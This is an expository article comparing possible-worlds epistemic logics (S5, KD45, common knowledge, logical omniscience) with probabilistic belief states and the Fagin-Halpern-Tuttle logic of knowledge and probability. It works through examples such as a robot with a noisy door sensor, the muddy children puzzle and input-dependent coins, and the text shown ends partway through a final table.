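# Certain knowledge and uncertain belief in logic: Halpern-style epistemic logics compared with probabilistic states

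## Background: possible worlds, knowledge and probability

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), its modern form goes back to work that G. H. von Wright published in 1951 and to Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which interpreted both notions using possible worlds. Probability theory instead assigns a number to each thing an agent might believe. The choice between the two approaches is whether a logic should record what an agent is sure of or how sure it is. Hájek and Lin (2017) find a similar divide in philosophy at large, where traditional epistemologists study knowledge and belief while Bayesian ones study credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1.

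Computer scientists took up epistemic logic for practical reasons. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) ask what a robot needs to know to open a safe, and how it can tell that it knows enough. They do not require agents to be people, and ascribe knowledge even to the wires of a computer system. In this usage, a machine knows whatever follows from the information it has, and this does not imply that it has a mind.

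A small example illustrates most of the ideas. A robot stands before a door that is open with probability 0.6 and shut with probability 0.4. Its sensor reports "open" or "shut" and is correct 90% of the time, whether the door is open or shut. The example is adapted from *Probabilistic Robotics* (Thrun, Burgard and Fox, 2005), where the two door states start out equally likely and the sensor errs more often when the door is open.

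### Knowledge as truth in every accessible world

The standard model in epistemic logic is the Kripke structure, which takes its name from the logician Saul Kripke. It consists of a non-empty set S of possible worlds, a valuation π that fixes which basic statements are true at each world, and an accessibility relation R_i for each agent i. The pair (s, t) belongs to R_i when agent i, given the information it has at world s, cannot rule out world t; t is then accessible from s. "Not" and "and" work as in ordinary logic. The one new clause concerns the operator K_i, where K_i φ reads "agent i knows φ":

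K_i φ is true at s if and only if φ is true at every world t such that (s, t) is in R_i.

Before the robot uses its sensor, two worlds are enough to model its situation: one in which the door is open and one in which it is shut. The robot has no information that distinguishes them, so both worlds are accessible from each. Let p stand for "the door is open", and write K_r for "the robot knows that". K_r p is true only if p holds at every accessible world, but p is false at the world where the door is shut. K_r ¬p is true only if p is false at every accessible world, but p is true at the world where the door is open. So the robot does not know whether the door is open or shut, whichever is the case. The structure would be the same whether the probability that the door is open were 0.6 or 0.99.

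The robot knows that it does not know that the door is open. Since ¬K_r p is true at both worlds, it is true at every accessible world, so K_r ¬K_r p holds. The robot can also know what another agent knows. Suppose an engineer on the far side of the door can see it plainly. From each world, only that same world is accessible to the engineer, who therefore knows whether the door is open. The robot does not know whether it is open, but knows that the engineer does. *A Model for Knowledge*, the second chapter of *Reasoning About Knowledge*, contains the same pattern with two agents and the weather in San Francisco, and adds that the ignorant agent knows it could find out by asking, provided the other is reliable.

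In both cases, two worlds are accessible from each other when the agent has the same information in both. Accessibility is then an equivalence relation. Every world is accessible from itself (reflexivity), if t is accessible from s then s is accessible from t (symmetry), and if t is accessible from s and u is accessible from t then u is accessible from s (transitivity). Other notions of accessibility give relations that lack some of these properties, which changes the logic.

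### The axioms, S5 and KD45

Five axioms matter here, as listed in *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty* (Halpern, 2013). Four of them each correspond to a condition on the accessibility relation.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words | Condition on accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | (K_i φ ∧ K_i(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ K_i ψ | If the agent knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, it knows ψ | None |
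| T | K_i φ ⇒ φ | Whatever the agent knows is true | Reflexive: each world is accessible from itself |
| 4 | K_i φ ⇒ K_i K_i φ | If the agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ | Transitive: a world two steps away is also one step away |
| 5 | ¬K_i φ ⇒ K_i ¬K_i φ | If the agent does not know φ, it knows that it does not | Euclidean: worlds accessible from the same world are accessible from each other |
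| D | ¬K_i false | The agent never knows a contradiction | Serial: from each world at least one world is accessible |

Axiom 5, for example, holds whenever the accessibility relation is Euclidean. Suppose the agent does not know φ at world s. Then φ is false at some world u accessible from s. Let t be any world accessible from s. Because the relation is Euclidean, u is also accessible from t, so the agent does not know φ at t either. Since this is true for every such t, the agent knows at s that it does not know φ.

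The system S5 combines axioms K, T, 4 and 5, and KD45 combines K, D, 4 and 5. Both also contain the axioms of propositional logic and two rules of inference: from φ and φ ⇒ ψ infer ψ, and from a theorem φ infer K_i φ. S5 is stronger because every reflexive relation is serial, so D follows from T. Axiom 4 is redundant in S5, but many authors list it for clarity. Axioms 4 and 5 give both systems full introspection. KD45 lacks axiom T, which guarantees truth, so logicians use it for belief and read the operator as "believes".

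A robot that takes it for granted that the door is open (p) illustrates the difference between knowledge and belief. From either world, the only world accessible to it is the one where the door is open. If the door is in fact shut, the robot believes p although p is false, so T fails. D, 4 and 5 still hold, and the robot is still right about what it believes.

Philosophers have disputed the introspection axioms, 4 and 5. Hintikka accepted 4 but rejected 5. On his account, an agent must consider possible a world where it knows more than it does now. But the present world is not possible from that one, because the agent knows less in the present world. Accessibility is therefore not symmetric, so 5 fails. Timothy Williamson has argued against 4 for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation. Fagin and colleagues, like many others, still use S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief.

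A different objection to axiom K is that, together with the second rule of inference, it makes the agent logically omniscient. The agent knows every theorem and every consequence of what it knows, however long the proof. No choice of accessibility relation avoids this, because K and the rule hold in all Kripke structures. Omniscience is tolerable if "knows" means "has information from which it follows", but it is plainly too strong if "knows" describes the conclusions that a person or a program with limited time has actually reached.

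### Credence and conditioning

A finite probability space consists of a finite set S of worlds and a function pr that gives each world a number of at least 0, so that the numbers sum to 1. The probability of a statement is the sum of the numbers for the worlds at which it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents these conditions as norms for an agent's credences, but the same encyclopedia's *Logic and Probability* notes that formal systems joining logic with probability are compatible with all the common interpretations of probability. For example, the 0.6 for the door could instead be the share of mornings on which somebody leaves it open. In what follows, 0.6 is the robot's credence.

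The best-known argument that credences should obey these rules is the Dutch book argument, which starts from betting. Suppose an agent has credence 0.75 that the door is open and 0.30 that it is shut, which adds up to more than 1. Suppose it will also pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the door is open, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if the door is shut. If it buys both, it spends $105 and collects $100 whether the door is open or shut. Critics answer that someone who dislikes gambling may be confident and still refuse the bet. Some Bayesians prefer to argue from accuracy. They argue that for any credences that break the rules, the agent could have had other credences that are closer to the truth in every possible world.

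The probabilistic agent is idealised too. A logical truth holds at every world, so the agent assigns it credence 1 even if nobody has proved it. Logical omniscience therefore gives neither approach an advantage, at least in these basic versions.

Credences change by conditioning. When the agent learns E and nothing else, it sets the credence of every world incompatible with E to zero. It then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they again sum to 1, and recomputes the credence of each statement from the new numbers. In a formula, provided that pr(E) is greater than 0,

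pr(A | E) = pr(A and E) / pr(E).

The common factor preserves the ratios between probabilities. If the agent considered one world where E is true twice as likely as another before learning E, it still does afterwards. This seems right, since E by itself gives no reason to favour either world.

### The first sensor reading

To apply this to the robot, we must include the sensor's report in the description of each world. This gives four worlds, and the probability of each is the door's probability (0.6 or 0.4) multiplied by the sensor's (0.9 or 0.1). Suppose the sensor reports "open".

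| Door | Report | Credence before | Credence after the report "open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "open" | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93 |
| Open | "shut" | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0 |
| Shut | "open" | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.58 ≈ 0.07 |
| Shut | "shut" | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0 |

The probability of an "open" report was 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58, so the robot's credence that the door is open rises from 0.6 to 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93. A "shut" report would have lowered it to 0.06/0.42, or about 0.14.

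The sensor's "open" reading rules out the two worlds in which it reads "shut", so two of the four worlds remain accessible. The robot knows that the sensor read "open", because this is true in both. It does not know that the door is open, because in one of them the door is shut and the sensor is wrong. More readings would not change this as long as each of them could be wrong. After ten "open" readings in a row, a world in which all ten were errors is still accessible, although its probability is tiny. A sensor that never erred would rule out the worlds in which the door is shut, but whether a credence of 1 always amounts to knowledge is a separate question.

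*A Model for Knowledge* offers the rule of thumb that the fewer worlds an agent considers possible, the less uncertain it is. Here the number of worlds has halved, but what the robot knows about the door, as expressed by K_r, has not changed. The example helps to distinguish several conditions that the word "uncertainty" covers.

An agent may not know whether something is true. The robot does not know p as long as the door is shut in at least one accessible world. Knowledge is a yes-or-no matter, and the robot lacks it both before and after the report. An agent may also have a middling credence, which is a matter of degree. The robot is much less sure that the door is open at 0.6 than at 0.93. Finally, an agent may be unsure what its own credence is, as the robot would be if it could not tell whether its estimate was 0.6 or 0.8. The example does not include this kind of uncertainty, because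 the robot has a single distribution and no doubt about which one it is.

In plain epistemic logic, the agent has only a set of accessible worlds, and whatever it knows is certain. Fagin, Halpern and Mark Tuttle developed logics that keep the operator K_i and add probability formulas such as w_i(φ) ≥ b, which means that agent i gives φ a probability of at least b. An agent can then know for certain how probable an event is. Dix, Nanni and Subrahmanian (1999), in *Probabilistic Agent Programs*, contend that this still leaves the agent's beliefs certain, and they propose agents whose own state is uncertain, with certain beliefs as a special case. In much of planning and robotics, the agent has no knowledge operator and acts on a belief state, a single probability distribution over states of the world that it updates by conditioning. Thrun (2000), in *Probabilistic Algorithms in Robotics*, conjectures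 that a robot that tracks its own uncertainty and acts on it will outperform one that does not.

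## The case for representing knowledge as certain

After one "open" reading, the robot had a credence of 0.93 that the door was open, but it still did not know this. Defenders of knowledge without degrees accept this conclusion because they hold that an agent knows something only if its information rules out error. A credence of 0.93, or even 0.999, leaves error possible.

The distinction between knowledge and high credence is useful in network engineering. When a computer sends a packet over a line that sometimes loses packets, it keeps a copy until it receives an acknowledgement. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, observe that protocol designers explain this in terms of knowledge. Once the sender has the acknowledgement, it knows that the packet arrived and can safely discard the copy. Suppose the sender instead discarded each copy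 as soon as its credence in delivery reached 0.999. If losses are independent, the probability that the first 1,000 packets all arrived would be only about 0.37. By contrast, an agent that knows each of 1,000 facts also knows their conjunction, because all of them hold at every accessible world.

### Runs, points and local states

We need a model of the whole system to state exactly what the sender knows. In *Common knowledge revisited*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) give each agent a local state, which encodes the information the agent has at a given moment. An environment state records everything else that matters, such as packets still in transit. The environment state and the local states together make up a global state. A run r is a function from times 0, 1, 2, … to global states, so it describes one complete way events could unfold. A system is a set of runs, and a point (r,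 m) is the situation in run r at time m.

The points serve as the possible worlds. Let r_i(m) be agent i's local state at the point (r, m). Two points are indistinguishable to the agent if its local state is the same at both, and this gives the clause for knowledge:

Agent i knows φ at a point (r, m), written K_i φ, if and only if φ is true at every point (r′, m′) of the system where i has the same local state, meaning r′_i(m′) = r_i(m).

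When a single packet is sent once, there are three kinds of run: the packet gets lost, the packet arrives but the acknowledgement gets lost, or both arrive. The sender's local state consists of what it has sent and received. In the first two cases this is "sent, nothing back", so the sender does not know whether the packet arrived. In the third case the acknowledgement changes the local state. The packet has arrived at every point where the sender has this new state, so the sender knows that it arrived.

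This guarantee depends on which runs the designer included. If we add a run in which a faulty receiver acknowledges a packet it never got, the sender no longer knows that its packet arrived, even in runs where nothing goes wrong. Similarly, the robot can't know from its sensor that the door is open, because in some runs the sensor reads "open" while the door is shut. Knowledge is therefore certain only relative to the runs in the model, and an agent's supposed knowledge can be false if the model omits a run that could happen.

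The designer also decides what counts as the agent's information, and Halpern and Moses consider several options. An agent whose local state contains its complete history never forgets that it once knew something, while one whose local state contains only the present contents of its memory may forget. In the extreme case, the agent has the same information at every point, so it cannot tell any points apart, but it still knows every fact that holds throughout the system.

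Whichever option the designer picks, knowledge is true and introspective by construction. Having the same local state is an equivalence relation between points, so all the axioms of S5 hold. The agent does not need to reflect on itself to know that it knows φ. Its local state settles whether it knows φ, and that state is the same at every point it cannot distinguish from the actual one. Fagin and colleagues call this an external notion of knowledge, because the system's designer ascribes it and the agent need not compute what it knows or be able to answer questions about it.

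Hintikka reached axiom 4 by a different argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs. Suppose my evidence for a claim does not rule out that I fail to know it. Further inquiry could then reveal that I do not know it, which would give me a reason to stop believing it. My evidence was therefore not conclusive. So if knowledge requires conclusive evidence, whoever knows something also knows that they know it. Hintikka stressed that the argument works only for a very strong notion of knowledge. The local-state definition is also a strong notion, but Fagin and colleagues hold that no single model of knowledge is right and that different notions suit different applications.

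### Three children, two muddy foreheads

The muddy children puzzle is the standard demonstration of what this language can do. There are three children, and children 1 and 3 have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not its own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy. He then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if their own forehead is muddy. The children, who are truthful and reason perfectly, all answer at the same time.

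We can write each world as three digits, with 1 for a muddy forehead and 0 for a clean one. The actual world is 101. Child 1 sees that child 2 is clean and child 3 is muddy, so the worlds accessible to it are 101 and 001. For child 2 they are 101 and 111, and for child 3 they are 101 and 100.

| Event | Worlds it removes | Worlds left | Who now knows about their own forehead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | All eight | Nobody |
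| The father's announcement | 000 | Seven | Nobody |
| First question: all answer "no" | 100, 010, 001 | 110, 101, 011, 111 | Children 1 and 3 |
| Second question: 1 and 3 answer "yes", 2 answers "no" | 110, 011, 111 | 101 | All three |

The first round of answers removes the worlds with exactly one muddy child. In such a world, the muddy child would see two clean foreheads and, having heard the father, would answer "yes", but nobody does. Child 1 can now rule out 001, so it knows that it is muddy. Child 3 rules out 100 in the same way. Child 2 learns its own state only from the second round. If it were muddy too, the others would still be unsure, so when they answer "yes", it knows that its own forehead is clean.

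Oddly, the father only tells the children something they already know, since each of them can see at least one muddy forehead, yet they would never find out whether their own foreheads are muddy if he said nothing. Without the announcement, in each of the eight worlds, every child considers possible another world that differs only in whether that child's own forehead is muddy. All three would therefore answer "no" whatever the truth was, and their answers would remove no worlds.

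The announcement changes what the children know about each other's knowledge. Let q stand for "at least one child is muddy". Before the announcement, K_1 q and K_3 q are both true. But child 1 considers 001 possible, and in that world child 3 sees two clean foreheads and considers 000 possible. So K_1 K_3 q is false, meaning child 1 does not know that child 3 knows q. Child 1 does know this after the announcement, and it could not learn anything from child 3's "no" before then. The solution depends on one child's knowledge of another child's ignorance, which the language expresses directly by nesting one operator inside another.

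### Common knowledge

For larger groups the nesting has to go deeper. Let E φ mean that everyone in the group knows φ, E²φ that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A fact φ is common knowledge, written C φ, if E^k φ is true for every k ≥ 1. Equivalently, φ holds at every world reachable from the actual one by any finite chain of steps, each to a world accessible to some member of the group. Before the father speaks, a step for child 1 leads from 101 to 001, and a step for child 3 then leads to 000, where q is false. So E q is true but E²q is not. With k muddy children, E^(k−1) q holds before the announcement and E^k q does not. The children need E^k q to solve the puzzle, and the father's announcement provides it by making q common knowledge.

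The father can make q common knowledge only by announcing it in public. If he took each child aside and told it that somebody was muddy, he would achieve nothing. Fagin and colleagues describe a variant in which the children have hidden microphones on one another. Every child then knows that all the others have been told, but q is still not common knowledge, because nobody knows that the others were listening in. A public announcement puts all the children in a situation where each of them knows both that q is true and that they are all in this situation. The fixed-point axiom, C φ ⇔ E(φ ∧ C φ), expresses this principle. Common knowledge arises for all the children at once, so they do not have to reason through infinitely many levels.

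This simultaneity makes common knowledge hard to attain. In an example from *Common knowledge revisited*, Alice sends Bob a message that is certain to arrive within ε seconds but does not state when she sent it. After ε seconds, Alice knows that Bob knows she sent it. Each further level of "Alice knows that Bob knows" takes another ε seconds, so the message never becomes common knowledge, even if ε is a nanosecond. If they share a clock and the message states that Alice sent it at time m, it becomes common knowledge at time m + ε. This matters most for agents that must act at the same moment, as in the coordinated attack problem. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) redefines common knowledge so that analyses based on it still work in dynamic settings where the traditional kind does not arise.

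### Evidence that falls short of a guarantee

Individual knowledge is just as sensitive to small doubts. Suppose that a child who knows the answer is distracted one time in a hundred and says "no" anyway. After the first round, child 1 can no longer rule out 001, because child 3 might have known that it was muddy and still said "no". So child 1 does not know (K_1) that it is muddy, just as it did not before anyone answered. But if child 1 began with equal credence in 101 and 001, conditioning on child 3's "no" raises its credence in 101 from 0.5 to 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

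The puzzle avoids this by assuming that the children see, hear, reason and answer without error, and that all of this is common knowledge. Such assumptions are part of the specification for many computer protocols, but they are much less plausible for a robot with a noisy sensor. Halpern and Moses mention that one can put a probability measure on the set of runs, but the clause for K_i does not use it.

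### Logical omniscience

Another objection to the possible-worlds approach is that it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that agents know every consequence of what they know. In his 1975 paper *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, Hintikka (1989) grants that this assumption is "obviously mistaken" about people and seems to raise a serious objection to the approach.

Hintikka at first tried to defend the principle that agents know everything that follows from what they know. In his 1962 book, he proposed that if we can show someone, by an argument they would accept, that q follows from what they know, it would be indefensible for them to keep denying that they know q. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that this defence does not match the logic. Almost anyone would accept that nothing is red all over and green all over at once, yet the logic does not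 entail that everyone knows it. Conversely, the logic counts agents as knowing whatever validly follows from what they know, even when the argument is too long for any human to follow or relies on classical rules that an intuitionist would reject. Replacing "an argument they would accept" with "a proof" would make the defence circular, since it would then amount to the claim that agents know the consequences of what they know because these are consequences.

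The local-state account does not need this defence, since it never appeals to what an agent would accept. But as *A Model for Knowledge* concedes, a child who is not very bright may have all the information needed to answer "yes" and still fail to work out the answer. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, point to computer security, where the whole analysis may rest on an adversary's inability to factor a large number. An omniscient adversary would know the factors. They compare several ways of modelling such limits, three of which change what it takes to know φ:

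- Awareness adds a condition. Each world comes with a set of formulas that the agent is aware of, and the agent knows φ only if φ is in this set and also true at every accessible world.
- Algorithmic knowledge replaces the condition about worlds. The agent has an algorithm that answers "yes", "no" or "?" to each formula, and it knows φ if the answer is "yes".
- Impossible worlds keep the original clause but let the agent consider worlds that break the laws of logic. In such a world a simple list determines which formulas are true, and it may include both φ and ¬φ, or neither.

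The best choice depends on why the agent falls short. Awareness suits an agent who has never thought of some possibility. Algorithmic knowledge suits an eavesdropper whose methods we can specify, such as one that can split messages and decrypt them with keys it already has, but cannot break a code. If we don't know the eavesdropper's methods, awareness is more convenient.

Suppose that Alice wonders whether some large number is prime. Intuitively, she considers two worlds possible, one where it is prime and one where it is not. Only one of these is logically possible, so we need an impossible world to represent her uncertainty. An awareness model can also leave her ignorant, but for the wrong reason, because in that model she considers only one answer possible and simply cannot compute it. However, it is often unclear which impossible worlds to include. Halpern and Pucella suggest starting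 from a rough description of the situation and discarding only the worlds that fail a simple test. Such a test might show that 3 is prime but not that 2^24,036,583 − 1 is.

In one sense all these approaches are equally expressive, because each can represent an agent that knows any finite set of formulas. The awareness approach can do this only if it allows agents that consider no world possible. Every formula then holds trivially at all accessible worlds, so the agent knows exactly what it is aware of. But this flexibility leaves no valid axioms about knowledge, not even the introspection axioms, so we can no longer draw general conclusions from the models about what agents know.

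The approaches are no longer equally expressive once probability is added, because a probability distribution needs at least one world. Halpern and Pucella compare awareness with impossible worlds, leaving out algorithmic knowledge because it does not depend on worlds. They find that awareness limits what the agent knows but not its probabilities. If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, the agent gives them the same probability even if it cannot tell that they are equivalent. Alice would have to give "this number is prime" a probability of 0 or 1, because it has the same truth value in every logically possible world. That is acceptable if the probabilities are objective, but not if they represent Alice's credences.

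With impossible worlds, she can give 0.6 to the world where the number is prime and 0.4 to the one where it is not. But most of the laws of probability then fail. The probabilities of the worlds still add up to 1, but those of φ and ¬φ need not, and the probability of a single formula only has to lie between 0 and 1. For example, an agent might give 0.70 to a world where only φ is true, 0.25 to one where only ¬φ is true and 0.05 to one where both are true. Its credences are then 0.75 in φ and 0.30 in ¬φ, the same credences that guaranteed the bettor a loss in the Dutch book argument.

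## Certain knowledge about uncertain events: the logic of Fagin, Halpern and Tuttle

If every world an agent considers possible obeys the laws of logic, we can add probabilities to a Kripke structure with no idealisation beyond logical omniscience. Fagin and Halpern (1994), in *Reasoning about knowledge and probability*, did this in a language with both the operator K_i and numerical probabilities. We can then write that the robot does not know whether the door is open but knows that the probability of its being open is 0.6. But the language does not determine which probabilities an agent should have. Halpern and Tuttle (1993), in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, argue that this depends on whom the agent is betting against.

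### One language for knowledge and probability

The language keeps everything in epistemic logic and adds probability formulas of the form

a_1 w_i(φ_1) + … + a_k w_i(φ_k) ≥ b,

where a_1, …, a_k and b are rational numbers and w_i(φ) is the probability that agent i gives to φ. Here φ can be any formula of the language, including one about knowledge or probability. The sign ≥ is enough for all comparisons. For w_i(φ) ≤ b we write −w_i(φ) ≥ −b, and w_i(φ) = b is the conjunction of the two inequalities.

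The sums let us compare probabilities without specifying their values. For example, "φ is at least twice as probable as ψ" becomes w_i(φ) − 2w_i(ψ) ≥ 0. They also express conditional probabilities without division. Let p again stand for "the door is open", and q for "the sensor reads 'open'". Then "p has probability at least 0.9 given q" becomes w_r(p ∧ q) − 0.9 w_r(q) ≥ 0. With the robot's initial numbers, the left-hand side is 0.54 − 0.9 × 0.58 = 0.018, so the formula is true.

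All the terms in one formula belong to the same agent, so we cannot write directly that agent 1 considers φ more probable than agent 2 does. We can still write that agent 1's probability is at least 0.7 and agent 2's is below 0.7. In *Knowledge and Probability*, van der Meyden lets a single formula mix the probabilities of several agents.

To interpret the language, Fagin and Halpern add a probability assignment P to the Kripke structure. For each agent i and world s, it supplies a probability space P(i, s). This consists of a set S(i, s) of worlds, a collection of subsets of S(i, s) that have a probability, known as the measurable sets, and the probabilities themselves. The truth clause is:

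w_i(φ) ≥ b is true at s if and only if, in the space P(i, s), the set of worlds where φ is true has probability at least b.

We evaluate a longer sum in the same way, replacing each term w_i(φ_j) with the probability of φ_j. The clause for K_i is unchanged. So the structure has an accessibility relation for knowledge and a separate probability assignment for probability, and so far nothing connects them.

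### Knowing a probability

Before the robot uses its sensor, suppose that it has the same probability space at both worlds, with 0.6 for the world where the door is open and 0.4 for the other. Then w_r(p) = 0.6 is true at both worlds, which gives

¬K_r p ∧ K_r(w_r(p) = 0.6).

The robot does not know that the door is open, but it knows that it assigns this a probability of 0.6. If that probability were 0.99, different formulas would be true, which is not the case in plain epistemic logic. After the "open" reading, K_r(w_r(p) ≥ 0.93) is true, but K_r p is still false.

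In general, K_i(w_i(φ) ≥ b) means "agent i knows that the probability it gives φ is at least b". The number b is a lower bound on that probability, not a degree of knowledge. The agent either knows the bound or does not, and if it does, the bound is correct by axiom T. An agent can therefore be uncertain about φ and still know for certain a bound on its probability.

Without K_i in front, w_i(φ) ≥ b concerns only the agent's probability space at the actual world, and the space may differ at other accessible worlds. *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (Tomović, Ognjanović and Doder, 2019) gives the example of an agent that considers two scenarios possible, one where the probability of φ is 1/2 and one where it is 1/4. Whichever scenario is actual, the agent knows only that the probability is at least 1/4 and at most 1/2.

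Agents can also know each other's probabilities. In an example from van der Meyden, agents 1 and 2 each toss a fair coin and see only their own. If agent 1's coin lands heads, agent 1 assigns probability 1 to that outcome and agent 2 assigns it 1/2. Agent 1 knows that agent 2's probability is 1/2, because agent 2 assigns 1/2 in both worlds that agent 1 considers possible.

### The axioms

The axioms fall into groups. One covers propositional logic and another is S5 for each operator K_i. The probability axioms are the familiar laws, written in the language itself:

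- w_i(φ) ≥ 0.
- w_i(true) = 1.
- w_i(φ ∧ ψ) + w_i(φ ∧ ¬ψ) = w_i(φ).
- w_i(φ) = w_i(ψ) whenever φ and ψ are provably equivalent.

The last of these builds logical omniscience into the probabilities.

The remaining group is elementary algebra, and *Reasoning with Probabilities* (Pacuit and Sack, 2009) lists its rules. We may reorder the terms of an inequality, add or delete terms with coefficient 0, multiply both sides by a positive number, and add two inequalities. For any sum t and number b, either t ≥ b or t ≤ b, and if t ≥ b, then t is greater than every number smaller than b.

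A short derivation shows how the groups are used together. If we put "true" for φ and p for ψ in the additivity axiom, we get w_i(true ∧ p) + w_i(true ∧ ¬p) = w_i(true). The right-hand side is 1, "true ∧ p" is equivalent to p, and "true ∧ ¬p" is equivalent to ¬p, so w_i(p) + w_i(¬p) = 1.

These axioms are sound and complete for structures in which every formula defines a measurable set, meaning that they prove exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every such structure. The completeness proof starts from a formula θ that the axioms do not refute and builds a structure in which θ is true. As Pacuit and Sack explain, the worlds of this structure are the maximal consistent sets of subformulas of θ and their negations, so there are only finitely many. At each world, an agent's probability formulas become a system of linear inequalities, with one unknown for the probability of each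 world. The system has a solution, because otherwise one could use the algebraic axioms to derive a contradiction from the formulas at that world, which are consistent. The solution gives the agent's probabilities there.

None of these axioms contains both K_i and w_i, so the robot could know that the door is open and still assign probability 0 to its being open. This can happen when S(r, s) contains only worlds that the robot has ruled out.

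### Conditions that tie knowledge to probability

Fagin and Halpern consider four optional conditions that exclude such cases or further restrict how probabilities vary between worlds and agents. Each condition has a matching axiom, and adding the axioms for any selection of the conditions gives a complete system for the structures that satisfy those conditions. In the table, an i-probability formula is a probability formula whose outermost terms all belong to agent i.

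| Condition | Definition | Axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Every world in S(i, s) is accessible to i from s | K_i φ ⇒ w_i(φ) = 1 |
| Objectivity | P(i, s) = P(j, s) for all agents i and j | Any i-probability formula implies the same formula with w_j in place of its outermost w_i |
| Uniformity | If t is in S(i, s), then P(i, t) = P(i, s) | φ ⇒ w_i(φ) = 1, if φ is an i-probability formula or the negation of one |
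| State-determined probability | If t is accessible to i from s, then P(i, t) = P(i, s) | φ ⇒ K_i φ, if φ is an i-probability formula or the negation of one |

Consistency rules out a robot that knows the door is open but assigns probability 0 to its being open. If the robot knows p, p is true at every accessible world, so it is true at every world in S(r, s) and has probability 1. Linglib's *Knowledge-Probability Structures*, part of a library for the proof assistant Lean, includes a formal theorem on this link. The axiom does not allow us to infer knowledge from probability 1.

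Objectivity is reasonable for a coin that everybody is watching and nobody has tossed yet. It fails when agents condition on private information. For example, the engineer who can see the door gives "open" a probability of 1 or 0, while the robot gives it 0.6.

Uniformity and state-determined probability make an agent certain of its own credences. Under state-determined probability, the agent has the same probability space at every accessible world. If it gives φ probability 0.6, it does so at all of these worlds, so it knows that it does. Under uniformity, the space is the same at every world within S(i, s), so the agent gives probability 1 to the fact that its probability for φ is 0.6. But it may not know that its probability is 0.6, because worlds outside S(i, s) can be accessible too. As van der Meyden notes, consistency and state-determined probability together imply uniformity. Consistency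 makes every world in S(i, s) accessible, and state-determined probability gives every accessible world the same space.

Neither consistency nor objectivity makes an agent certain of its own probabilities. Suppose that the robot gives p probability 0.6 at the world where the door is open and 0.8 at the world where it is shut, and that both worlds are accessible and belong to both spaces. Consistency holds, and objectivity holds trivially because there is only one agent, but the robot does not know whether its probability for p is 0.6 or 0.8. Dix, Nanni and Subrahmanian's objection that the logic leaves an agent's beliefs certain therefore applies to structures with uniformity or state-determined probability, but the logic requires neither condition.

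Tomović and colleagues extend the logic to formulas that quantify over objects, and allow infinitely many agents. They keep knowledge and probability independent by default and show how to add conditions such as consistency. With quantifiers and common knowledge in the language, no complete system can have only finite proofs, so they admit rules with infinitely many premises. One such rule lets us infer that an agent's probability for φ is exactly 1 if it is at least 1 − 1/n for every positive whole number n. The rule needs all of these premises because any finite number of them is compatible with a probability below 1.

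### A coin that depends on an input bit

Consistency and uniformity still leave a choice of probability spaces, and an example from Halpern and Tuttle shows why the choice is not obvious. Agent 1 receives an input bit, 0 or 1, and then tosses a coin. The coin is fair if the bit is 0 and lands heads with probability 2/3 if the bit is 1. Agent 2 knows all this but sees neither the bit nor the toss. What is the probability of heads?

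There are four worlds, one for each combination of bit and outcome. The two coins give us the probability of each outcome for a given bit, but nothing tells us how probable the bits are. If someone supplies a probability x that the bit is 1, we can calculate

(1 − x) × 1/2 + x × 2/3 = 1/2 + x/6.

For x = 1/2, the probability of heads is 7/12, and other values of x give probabilities from 1/2 to 2/3. If x isn't specified, heads has no single probability. Van der Meyden gives a similar example that does specify the corresponding number. Alice picks with equal probability between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability 1/3, so the probability of heads is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/12.

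Halpern and Tuttle's remedy is to divide the worlds by input and give each part its own probability space. At the two worlds where the bit is 0, agent 2's space contains just these two worlds, with probability 1/2 each. At the other two worlds, heads has probability 2/3 and tails 1/3. Agent 2 considers all four worlds possible, so the following formula is true at each of them:

K_2(w_2(heads) = 1/2 ∨ w_2(heads) = 2/3).

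Agent 2 knows that the probability is one of two numbers, but not which. It also knows that the probability is at least 1/2.

This structure satisfies consistency and uniformity but not state-determined probability. If the bit is 0, agent 2 gives probability 1 to the statement that its probability of heads is 1/2, but does not know this statement, because worlds where the bit is 1 are accessible. It makes more sense to read w_2(heads) as the probability of heads given the actual bit than as the agent's own confidence, since the latter would be a very odd state of mind. K_2 then expresses the agent's ignorance of the bit.

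Halpern explains in *Knowledge and Probability in Distributed Systems* why designers of algorithms often prefer not to assign credences to unknowns like the bit in agent 2's case. Rabin's test for prime numbers makes random choices and can give a wrong answer. To show that it works, we want to prove that for every input, the random choices lead to the correct answer with high probability, without assuming any probability that the input will be, say, 127,531. If we divide the worlds by input, this becomes the claim that w(correct) is high at every world. The statement "the input is prime" then has probability 0 or 1, since all the worlds in one space have the same input.

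### Three probability spaces for one situation

In another example, which Pacuit and Sack attribute to Fagin, Halpern and Tuttle, the coin is always fair. Agent 1 receives a bit, tosses the coin and looks at it. It then performs one action if the coin agrees with the bit (heads agrees with 1, tails with 0) and a different action if it does not. Before the action, agent 2 has seen neither the bit nor the outcome. How probable is it that the coin agrees with the bit?

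Agent 2 considers all four combinations possible, but there are several ways to choose its probability space.

| Worlds in agent 2's space | Probability of heads | Probability that coin and bit agree |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1/2 | None |
| The two with the actual bit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The actual world only | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

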